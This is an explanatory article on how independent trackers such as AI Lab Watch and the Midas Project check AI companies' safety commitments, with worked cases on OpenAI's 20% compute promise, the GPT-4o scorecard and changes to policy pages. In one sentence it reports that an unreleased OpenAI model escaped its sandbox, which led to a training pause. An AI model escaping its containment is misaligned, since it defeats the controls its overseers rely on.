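# How Independent Trackers Check AI Companies' Safety Commitments from Public Documents

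## The trackers and the documents they read

Trackers are people or small groups outside AI companies and government who check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. A commitment is a company's published statement that it will or will not do a particular thing. Two trackers have done the most to work out how to do this checking: AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit that Tyler Johnston founded. Both started in 2024 and rely mainly on public documents.

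Companies have made some of their safety commitments to governments and others in their own policies. The reports they publish with new models are the main source of evidence that they have kept these commitments.

### Promises to governments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary promises to the Biden administration, now usually called the White House commitments. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would:

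- test their systems before release, with independent experts doing part of the testing;
- share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, meaning the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or similar ways to mark AI-made content;
- report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short and what they are fit for;
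- give priority to research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the scope changed from models more powerful than any the industry had released, in the July 2023 version, to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, in the September version. They also find much of the wording too vague to show what a company must do to comply. For instance, almost any safety work could satisfy a promise to "advance AI safety research".

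The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they require companies to publish a document by a set date. Sixteen companies accepted these Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires a company to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it will keep the risk below them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the company must not develop or release the model at all.

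Under the same text, the companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly, and they may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or whose disclosure would increase risk. Each company must also explain "how, if at all", outsiders take part in judging whether it follows its framework, so a company could answer that they take no part.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

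A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. These three are the best-known frameworks, and all are slightly older than the Seoul promise to have one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks by December 2025. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight give conditions for halting development.

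The core of most frameworks is an if-then rule. For example, Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes at length, sets a threshold called "High" for biological weapons. A model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with basic relevant training, and the help must go beyond what that person could get from the tools available in 2021. Companies run tests to find out whether a new model has reached such a threshold. They might ask biologists to write questions and then compare the model's answers with those of experts. If the model has reached High, OpenAI must have suitable security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release.

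Every step in that chain involves judgement. Under the framework, someone at OpenAI decides how much help is "meaningful", whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's best performance (known as elicitation), and whether the safeguards are good enough. A few companies, including xAI, rely more on numerical test scores, which leave less room for disagreement.

Frameworks also change. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models from low to critical in four areas, including persuasion, and barred the release of any model that scored above medium with its safeguards in place. Version 2 has three areas and omits persuasion. A checker therefore has to know which version was in force when a model was released.

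A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. In the biological example, a tracker would check the system card for the test results, OpenAI's decision on whether the model had reached High, and the safeguards OpenAI then applied. Without a system card, an outsider usually has very little to compare with the framework.

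### Why outsiders began checking

In 2023 and 2024 the companies wrote these rules and judged their own compliance with them, and no public body verified the result. Wang and colleagues say a key design flaw of the White House commitments was that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did or report it to the public. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications for evidence from before the end of 2024. The sixteen companies averaged 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights. A zero means only that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct.

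In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for the Midas Project's newsletter, Gallagher objects to letting the companies lead because of their incentives. She grants the two points that made a decent case for it, that the companies understood their systems best and that ordinary regulation could not keep up. Her strongest evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

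Karnofsky does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls, so his account is no evidence of a breach. It is fairly strong evidence that a company should not be the only judge of whether its model has crossed a line, since he had no obvious reason to make the pressure sound worse than it was. (He was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development, in the version of the policy it released in February 2026.)

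### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. He had listed actions that leading AI companies could take to make AI safer, and he evaluated several companies on whether they took them. In his launch post he described the site as "unincorporated, unfunded" and "just me", and asked for help finding it an institutional home.

He also admitted that he was not sure what it was for. His original aim had involved getting public attention, but some weeks before the launch he realised he was not on track to get any. He published largely to learn from the feedback whether to continue. When readers urged him to make a simpler version for a wide audience, he answered that it would need the backing of a credible organisation and recognised experts to do the scoring. He expected someone else to build it soon.

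A month later, Stein-Perlman announced a page listing the companies' commitments and asked readers to tell him about any he had missed. He kept it separate from the AI Lab Watch scorecard, which was sensible because readers can use the list without sharing his view of what the companies ought to have promised, on which the scorecard depends. He later started a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine the companies' arguments that their models were safe. He stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, and because he had done the work alone, there was no one to take over.

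### The Midas Project

Johnston came from animal-welfare campaigning and modeled The Midas Project on it. Groups such as The Humane League had threatened to expose food companies that bought eggs from caged hens, and nearly all the large American companies had promised to stop. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) proposed putting the same kind of pressure on AI companies. His first target was Cognition, a start-up that makes a coding agent called Devin and that, as far as he could tell, had published no safety policy. When a commenter asked why he had not targeted the companies that train the largest models, he replied that The Midas Project had to start small because campaigns against bigger targets need more resources.

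The campaign achieved little. Cognition released an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers, whereas Johnston had asked for risk testing. In a funding appeal at the end of that year, he conceded that The Midas Project did not have "a strong track record of success" on its main goals. It had spent less than $25,000, and he was its only full-time employee. He had used some of the money to build a platform for monitoring changes in AI safety policies. Monitoring seems to have begun as one of the group's campaign tools and has since become a large part of its work.

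Two of The Midas Project's projects matter most for checking commitments. The first, the Seoul tracker, appeared on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing frameworks. The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The second, Watchtower, keeps a running record of changes to the major companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. One entry concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model whose release led to a dispute over what OpenAI's framework required.

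The Midas Project accepts no money from the companies it monitors, but it is not neutral. It has run a petition and an open letter against OpenAI, and it published *The OpenAI Files*, a long critical dossier on the company. Readers have good reason to check its findings before relying on them, and anyone can check those that rest on public documents. The work has also had personal consequences. In August 2025, a man came to Johnston's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Landymore reports that, according to Johnston, the company wanted to know about every former employee the group had spoken to.

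### Others doing similar work

Several larger or more academic groups cover neighbouring ground:

- METR keeps a public list of the frameworks and compares what is in them.
- At the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries.
- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies. Its reviewers, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.
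- ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* sets statements by companies and their leaders beside what they later did.
- Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has recorded the terms of twelve AI services twice a day since November 2025.
- AVERI, a nonprofit institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, argues for independent safety audits, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

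### What SB 53 changed

Since 1 January 2026, a company that breaks its own framework can also be breaking the law. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and bars them from making materially false statements about following it. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

The companies still write the framework, however. Gallagher reports that Anthropic complied with the law using a separate, much thinner document, which left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A checker now has to determine whether each promise is in the document the law covers.

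### The order of the work

The checker first lists the commitments in the companies' own words, then saves a dated copy of each page or file that contains one, because companies edit and remove their pages. The checker compares each new copy with the previous one, line by line, to find what the company has added, cut or reworded. When a new model comes out, the checker compares its system card with the framework in force on that day. The last step is scoring, which some trackers skip.

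## Listing the commitments and making each one checkable

A list of commitments is mostly a collection of quotations. AI Lab Watch's commitments page is a good model for other trackers. Stein-Perlman gathered promises for it from companies' policies, pledges to governments, blog posts and executives' public statements. He copied the exact words and recorded the source and date of each. He set a low bar for inclusion, requiring only that a promise be relevant to AI safety and extreme risks, or "otherwise notable".

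A tracker needs the exact words of a commitment because people often drop the words that limit a promise when they repeat it. It also needs the source, because a company's formally adopted policy is better evidence of a commitment than an executive's remark in an interview, though a tracker may list both. It needs the date to determine which version of a policy applied and when any deadline falls.

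Some supposed promises have no wording for a tracker to copy. In 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, try a model before release. Stein-Perlman wrote that people at the institute and at one of DeepMind's rivals had told him privately that the article was "very wrong" and that other companies were sharing models too. Nobody had yet clarified for him what any of the companies had promised. If a company stops doing something it has done for years but never committed to, a tracker has no broken promise to report.

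A list like this also favours companies that promise little, because they have fewer commitments to break. When Stein-Perlman announced the page, he partly made up for this by naming some good commitments that no company had made.

ControlAI built its collection, *Artificial Guarantees*, for a different purpose, and many of its pairs of statements and actions concern opinions and lobbying rather than promises. In one, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years and then, according to ControlAI, lobbies against enforcing safety standards in California. In another, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warns of "lights out for all of us" and later predicts that human-level AI will "change the world much less than we think". Readers may well think less of both men, but neither broke a commitment in these examples, because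 neither had promised anything in those statements.

One pair comes closer to a commitment. In ControlAI's paraphrase, Anthropic undertakes not to advance state-of-the-art capabilities, but it then releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and advertises that the model "raises the industry bar for intelligence". A tracker would have to find Anthropic's original sentence before listing it as a commitment, because "we will not" would qualify but an expression of attitude such as "we do not want to" would not.

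### The parts of a promise

After listing the quotation, the tracker splits it into parts: who is making the promise, what they will do, what triggers the duty, their deadline, what exceptions they allow themselves, and what public evidence would show they did it.

*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile review of OpenAI's restructuring, includes a promise that has nearly all of these. The agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 gave the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, a year to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on 9 September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but complains that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now outside the company's board. That is a fair criticism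 of the requirement, but it does not mean the foundation broke it.

That was a condition OpenAI agreed with a state official. Voluntary commitments are seldom so exact, often because of the verb. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed "to work toward information sharing", which a company could do indefinitely without sharing anything. Another paragraph of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text contains two commitments. Companies will set out the processes they "intend to follow" if a model reaches a threshold, and they "commit not to develop or deploy" a model if they cannot keep the risk below it. A tracker should enter these separately, because companies can satisfy the first by publishing a plan, while the second obliges them to stop.

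Trackers need to record just as carefully when each commitment applies. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies promise thorough red-teaming, meaning organised attempts to make a system misbehave, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". This wording excludes models that a company uses only internally, however powerful they are, and lets the company decide which releases are major.

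The July 2023 version has a narrower scope. *Pulling out highlights from PDF of the voluntary commitments*, a forum post, quotes it as covering only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which leaves unclear what date "current" refers to. If it means the day a model is released, a company that always trailed the frontier could keep releasing models without triggering the duty. If it means July 2023, the duty covers nearly every major model released since then.

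According to the same passage, the companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. SB 53 covers published frameworks but not, for example, watermarks, so a tracker has to decide whether the law has ended all, some or none of the commitments. The cautious course is to keep them on the list with a note.

### Promises to publish and promises to act

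Anyone can check a promise to publish by looking for the document. For example, a reader can check whether each Seoul signatory had a safety framework on its website by February 2025, and whether OpenAI published the scorecard of model risks it once promised.

Outsiders mostly cannot check whether companies keep their promises to act. Stein-Perlman ran into this problem with security when he launched AI Lab Watch. A reader objected that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but he said it was hard to capture with objective criteria based on public information, and he asked for suggestions. The person who replied said that Google used physical security keys and other companies did not do so reliably, but was unsure what a good checklist would look like.

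Some actions are exceptions because outsiders can see them, such as appointing a director, releasing a model or opening a scheme for reporting vulnerabilities. A company can also make an action they can't see partly checkable by promising to publish an account of it, as the Seoul signatories did when they agreed to be transparent about how they carry out their other promises. Outsiders can then check that the account exists and is consistent with the company's other documents, but not that it is true. Wang and colleagues relied on the same kind of evidence for their 30 questions about the White House commitments.

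The Seoul text also says that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that sentence doesn't require that anyone outside the company be able to do so.

A tracker also has to separate commitments from plans. Stein-Perlman wants companies to explain what they expect to do in various situations, and to distinguish this from "making binding commitments". A company that changes a plan has not broken a commitment, and if trackers treated every plan as a commitment, companies would have good reason to stop publishing plans.

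The verb usually shows whether a statement is a commitment or only a plan or hope. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of a new research team, contains several plans and hopes: "we plan to share the fruits of this effort broadly", "we expect many teams to contribute", and "our goal is to solve" the main technical problems in four years. None of these is a commitment. But in the same post, OpenAI did commit to a specific amount when it wrote "we are dedicating" 20% of the compute it had secured to date.

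### The 20% promise

When OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, it promised to dedicate 20% of its compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The team was to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI made the promise twice in the post announcing the team, in slightly different words. In the opening paragraph, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

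Split into its parts, the promise looks like this:

- Who promises: OpenAI, in a post by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the team.
- The act: dedicating compute to superintelligence alignment, or to "this effort".
- The amount: 20% of what OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023. The post does not give the total.
- The trigger: none, so the promise applied at once.
- The deadline: July 2027.
- Exceptions: none.
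- Public evidence: none promised. OpenAI planned to share the research but did not undertake to report how much compute it used.

The words "secured to date" limit the promise most. A reader of the AI Lab Watch launch post thought the site should have given OpenAI credit for the promise, calling it a huge commitment of about 20% of the company's budget. Stein-Perlman replied that nobody outside could tell how much compute it was, and that it might be quite little by 2027 because the companies' use of compute was growing exponentially. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise with little compute. He added that even 5% of all its compute would be nice.

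Suppose OpenAI had an amount of compute C in July 2023 and its stock doubled every year. After four years it would have 16C. The promised amount would still be 0.2C, or 1.25% of the stock. If the stock tripled every year instead, it would reach 81C, and the share would be about 0.25%. These growth rates are only illustrations, since the post doesn't give OpenAI's real figures.

The wording also leaves unclear how the compute would be spread over time. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a source familiar with the team says OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

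A more generous reading is that "over the next four years" might also go with "secured", in which case OpenAI was promising a fifth of all the compute it had already arranged to receive up to 2027. At least one reader in an online discussion of the announcement was fairly sure it meant something like this.

To compare the readings, we can define one unit as the work OpenAI's July 2023 stock of compute could do in a year. If the stock doubled at the end of each year, OpenAI would have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units to use over the four years.

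| Reading | Units promised | Share of all compute over the four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the July 2023 stock each year | 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the July 2023 stock each year | 0.8 | 5.3% |
| 20% of all compute over the four years, if OpenAI had already arranged for all of it | 3.0 | 20% |

The largest reading is fifteen times the smallest, and OpenAI did not specify in its post which one it meant. People began leaving out the commitment's limits almost immediately. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), published the next day, quotes a post by Leike that "20% of compute is not a small amount". A year later, Brian Schatz and four other members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give safety research "20 percent of its computing resources". They cited the original announcement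 in a footnote but omitted the date from their description of the commitment.

### Whether OpenAI delivered the compute

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, then about 25 people, in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. They said its share of the regular quarterly compute budget was much smaller, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

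All six were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five agreed with Leike that the trouble got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one thought it had been there from the start. But Leike had already written under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which makes their main claim hard to dismiss.

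In the discussion of the AI Lab Watch launch, a few weeks before Kahn's article, one participant said they had heard OpenAI employees complain that Superalignment had too much compute. This is hearsay, but both accounts could be true, because a team of 25 might have far more compute per person than other teams and still have much less than a fifth of the company's total.

OpenAI replied to the senators at the end of July 2024. NDTV reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would continue to uphold the promise. In the letter, he described it as at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured", over a multi-year period, and wrote that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman posted a similar statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, that OpenAI was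 committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety. Because it omits "secured", his version is a far larger promise than the original if taken literally. But Altman introduced it with "as we said last july", so a tracker should probably record it as a careless restatement, not a new commitment.

Stein-Perlman called the company's reply "straightforward gaslighting" because everyone he knew of had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. He then clarified that OpenAI had not literally promised the compute to one team, since the fuller sentence in the announcement was about solving superintelligence alignment and OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the commitment by refusing to give the team compute, or even a plan for when it would get some.

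His correction was right, but Kwon's version does not fit the announcement either. OpenAI wrote there that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If compute for that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI has broadened the promise since making it, which makes it much easier to keep.

Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment. That is probably accurate for the team's ten months, but the deadline is July 2027, and the wording allows OpenAI to provide most of the compute near the end. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Some of those resources might count towards the promise. For now the fairest entry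 on a tracker's list is "not yet due", with the insiders' account and OpenAI's reply beside it. Even in July 2027, outsiders will be unable to check whether OpenAI kept the promise unless it publishes how much compute it had in 2023 and how much it has used for alignment since.

### Escape clauses

The 20% promise had no stated exceptions, but some safety frameworks have exceptions broad enough to cover almost anything. Johnston picked out two of them in February 2025, when Meta and Google published frameworks shortly before the Seoul deadline.

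Meta's security commitment was to limit access to a dangerous model to a small number of experts, and to protect the model against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston thought the words "commercially practicable" made the promise meaningless. He joked that on those terms a company could commit to writing a million-dollar check to anyone who asked. He took the clause to mean that Meta would do these things only if they were in its interest, which is how a company decides everything anyway.

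"Commercially practicable" is a subjective condition that only Meta can apply, because only Meta knows what the protection would cost and how much it is willing to pay. "Technically feasible" is easier to defend, because no company can honestly promise security that nobody knows how to build, and outside experts can at least argue about what is possible. The limit on access seems to apply without either condition, so a tracker can list it separately as a firm promise, although outsiders would struggle to verify it.

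Google's exception depended on other companies. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google reasoned that certain safeguards do much less good unless they are widespread. That is plausible, because securing one model achieves little if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one from a competitor.

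Johnston asked whether he had missed language in the Seoul commitments that let companies abandon their promises if others were doing worse or if it suited them commercially. The commitments contain no such language. They let companies revise their approaches, but the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control has no exception for competition or cost. Johnston was willing to accept such documents as statements of intention, which he thought were good to have and might help lawmakers later, but he wished the companies would label them that way.

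Although Stein-Perlman judges the companies strictly, he has argued for conditional promises. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, so he suggests that companies tie their safety measures to warning signs. A company that doubts the danger can then commit to acting if those signs appear. He also accepts the problem that Google raised. If a measure is burdensome and would achieve little when only one company takes it, he thinks the company should commit to taking it once it has assurance that all the other leading developers will do the same.

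But he adds that the company should explain how it could get that assurance, and Google's sentence includes no such explanation. Google did not name the organisations, define "similar" or promise to act once the others had. It wrote only that its adoption "may depend" on them, so it would be consistent with its text whether it went ahead without them or held back after they had all agreed. A tracker can credit Google with publishing a framework, as it promised in Seoul, but should list the safeguards in that version as intentions and quote the condition in full beside them.

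## Capturing pages and comparing versions

To show that a promise was once worded differently, a tracker needs a dated copy, or capture, of the page or file from before the change. The tracker can then compare it line by line with a capture from after the change. Programmers call this comparison a diff.

Software does most of the capturing and comparing, but people still choose which pages to track and decide whether a change matters.

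### Making a comparison

Most of the pages to watch come from the list of commitments, since every entry has a source. But companies often announce a policy on one page and keep the policy itself somewhere else. For example, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, on a short web page, but the framework itself is a separate file of at least 20 pages. A tracker who captures only the web page will miss edits to the file. Companies may also put a new version at a new address and leave the old file unchanged, so it helps to watch any page where a company lists all its versions.

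The tracker then decides how often to capture each page. Open Terms Archive captures 56 documents twice a day from a server in Bremen. The location matters because some websites show different text in different countries. These documents are mostly rules for users rather than safety frameworks, but the technique is the same. Frequent capture evidently doesn't need a large organisation. A legal clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started an earlier collection for Open Terms Archive in 2023, and volunteers later took it over. By the time it closed in December 2025, it covered 141 documents from 48 services.

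How often a tracker captures a page determines what it can miss. If it captures the page once a week and a company posts a sentence for only two days, the tracker has a two in seven chance of capturing the sentence, so it will probably miss it. With two evenly spaced captures a day, the tracker will catch anything that stays up for more than 12 hours.

Before comparing two captures, the software has to remove everything that isn't part of the policy, such as menus, cookie notices and links to recent news. Otherwise every new headline looks like a policy change. PDFs cause a different problem, because one added word can shift all the line breaks in a paragraph. Putting each sentence on its own line before the comparison solves this.

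The comparison program finds the longest series of lines that appear in both versions in the same order and treats those lines as unchanged. It marks any other line in the old version as removed and any other line in the new version as added. Suppose a page has paragraphs A, B, C and D, and the company moves B to the end. The longest shared series is A, C, D, so the program lists B as both a deletion and an addition, and someone who read only the deletions would think the company had dropped B.

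That is one reason a person has to read the result. Another is that the length of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "will" to "may" in one sentence can undo a commitment, while pages of text marked as changed may contain only new headings.

Some publishers do part of this work themselves. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company frameworks, has fields for when a company published each framework and last updated it. The British government's website, which hosts the Seoul commitments, has a dated log of page updates with a short note on each. A tracker can use such a log to learn when a page changed, but still needs a copy of the old text to check the publisher's description of the change.

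### Dating a change

Two captures of a page can show that it changed between them, but not exactly when. If a sentence is missing on Monday and present on Friday, a tracker should give that range as the date of the change, not Friday alone. The company may also have edited the page several times that week, and the comparison shows only the net result.

The new text sometimes narrows the range of dates on which a company could have changed a page. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that logs changes to companies' policy pages, compared captures of OpenAI's safety page from 2 June and 19 August 2026 and found that OpenAI had reorganised it at some point in those eleven weeks. The new version linked to an article that OpenAI published on 18 August, and ConductAtlas captured that version at 00:06 UTC on 19 August, which was 5:06 p.m. on 18 August in California. OpenAI must therefore have added the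 link within a few hours of publishing the article, but it could have made the other changes at any time between the two captures.

The time difference also matters for deadlines, because a company in San Francisco that publishes a document on the evening of its deadline will appear to be a day late in an archive that uses Universal Time.

### Public archives and private copies

Trackers can make their own captures or use those in a public archive, the best known of which is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Neither the tracker nor the company controls it, and readers can open the same capture to check a quotation. However, it may save an obscure policy page only a few times a year, some pages don't load properly in it, and website owners can ask it to exclude their sites.

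A tracker can capture pages itself on a fixed schedule, but readers then have to trust that it hasn't altered the captures. ConductAtlas partly deals with this by publishing a hash for each capture. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different string. If the tracker publishes the hash on the day of the capture, anyone can later confirm that the copy hasn't changed. The hash can't prove that the company's website showed that text, so a tracker who notices an important change should also ask a public archive to save the page straight away.

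Copies of policies also remain available in collections made for other purposes. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, has a plain-text copy of the framework OpenAI published in December 2023. Plain text is easier to compare than a PDF, but the tracker should check a few passages against the original file in case the conversion introduced errors.

### False alarms

On 21 July 2026, ConductAtlas recorded an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The only change was that OpenAI had replaced a link to an article about teenagers' access to AI with a link to a newer article about models that work on long tasks. Three weeks later, ConductAtlas recorded another update, and again OpenAI had only swapped one featured article for another.

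ConductAtlas rated both changes as low in severity, and in its July summary it correctly described the change as editorial. But in its August summary it described the framework as now leading with the new article, as if OpenAI had changed its policy. The captured page had only eight sentences, so it was evidently the short announcement, not the framework. Ignoring the featured links would have prevented both alerts.

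When OpenAI redesigned its safety page, it removed the April 2025 Preparedness Framework from the featured resources and put newer material there, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI had only stopped featuring the link, and it still referred to the framework as current in an article published on 18 August. A tracker in a hurry might have made a more serious mistake here by reporting that OpenAI had taken the framework down.

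If a company changes a page's address, the tracker's program may capture an error message and mark every sentence of the old policy as deleted. Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to help "restore failing terms", so captures evidently fail regularly. Before reporting a deletion, a tracker should search the company's site for a distinctive sentence from the missing text and capture the page again the next day.

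### The GPT-4o scorecard

In 2024 Stein-Perlman used archived captures to check whether OpenAI had kept a promise about GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May that year. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to maintain a public, frequently updated scorecard. The scorecard was to show the level of risk before and after safeguards in each of the four categories OpenAI tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's ability to act autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

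At launch, OpenAI wrote only that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category. The captures show what happened next:

- **13 May:** The GPT-4o page has no scorecard.
- **24 July:** The page is much the same as in May.
- **26 July:** A section headed "Risk Scorecard" has appeared near the bottom, with the words "Updated May 8, 2024".

So OpenAI added the section sometime in a roughly two-day period in late July. The section is dated 8 May, but it can't have appeared on that page then, because 8 May was before the launch and the section is missing from two later captures. Perhaps OpenAI finished its assessment on 8 May. The captures don't show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, but a reader who saw only the new page could easily have thought the scorecard had been there since the launch.

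The section also fell short of what OpenAI had promised. It gave one overall level, medium, defined as the highest level in any category. This added very little to the launch statement, which had already said that no category was above medium. That left 16 possible combinations of low and medium across the four categories, and the overall level ruled out only the one in which all four were low.

About a week after the section appeared, Stein-Perlman complained in a post that OpenAI was not following its own framework. He wrote that it would probably have been fine if OpenAI had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan, but that it was instead taking credit for a framework it had not carried out. Five days later, on 8 August, OpenAI published the full system card, which rated persuasion as medium and the other three categories as low. Stein-Perlman added a note to his post saying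 that this was most of what he had wanted, though he thought the card gave too little detail about the tests.

The dates are weak evidence that the complaint worked. The scorecard section was already there before the post, so the post can't have caused OpenAI to add it. Stein-Perlman had made the same criticism several times before, so he might have had some influence earlier. But the five US senators who asked about the 20% promise had written to Altman on 22 July, when the section was still two days from its last confirmed absence, and their letter is at least as likely a cause. OpenAI had probably written most of the system card before the complaint, since few companies could test a model, write up the results and get them approved in five days. The complaint may have sped it up or made no difference. To find out, someone would need OpenAI's internal messages or an account from someone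 involved.

### Anthropic's missing White House commitments

In March 2025, the Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed its White House commitments from its website. According to People of Color in Tech (2025), the deleted text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. A pledge about AI-generated sexual images stayed up. Anthropic had also changed the page's title from "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" to "Transparency Hub".

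Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the White House commitments and that the page still reflected its work on them. It said it would add a section showing where its progress matched the commitments, to avoid further confusion.

When text disappears between versions of a document, the company may have withdrawn a promise, moved or condensed the text while keeping the promise, or corrected something wrong or out of date. The comparison looks the same in all three cases, so the tracker has to look for other evidence.

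Here the new title and Anthropic's reply both suggest that the company was tidying the page. But President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, which gave companies a reason to distance themselves from Biden's policies. Tidying also doesn't explain very well why Anthropic removed the White House promises but kept the pledge on sexual images. Still, unless there is evidence that Anthropic stopped doing what it had promised, its explanation is the safer one to record.

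Anthropic had made these promises to the US government, and deleting them from a web page did not cancel them. A tracker should keep them on the list and note that Anthropic removed the text but says it still stands by the promises.

The page has changed again since then. The version Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026 organises the company's work by subject and names related commitments under most headings. In the sections on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public awareness, these include the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, but not the White House commitments. The page still covers much of the substance of the White House commitments. For example, Anthropic describes sharing information about risks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and says it does research on discriminatory outputs. A tracker would have to go through captures from the 16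 months in between to find out whether Anthropic ever added the section it had promised.

### OpenAI's list of changes

When a company rewrites a whole framework, the two versions may have so few sentences in common that the program marks nearly everything as changed. The list of commitments is then a better starting point. For each promise in the old version, the tracker looks for the corresponding sentence in the new one and records whether the promise is the same, stronger, weaker or gone. This takes longer, but it catches dropped promises, which are easy to miss when reading only the new document.

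Trackers can't rely only on a company's own summary of what it changed. After OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that it had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. Testers do it to find out what a model could do if someone deliberately trained it to cause harm.

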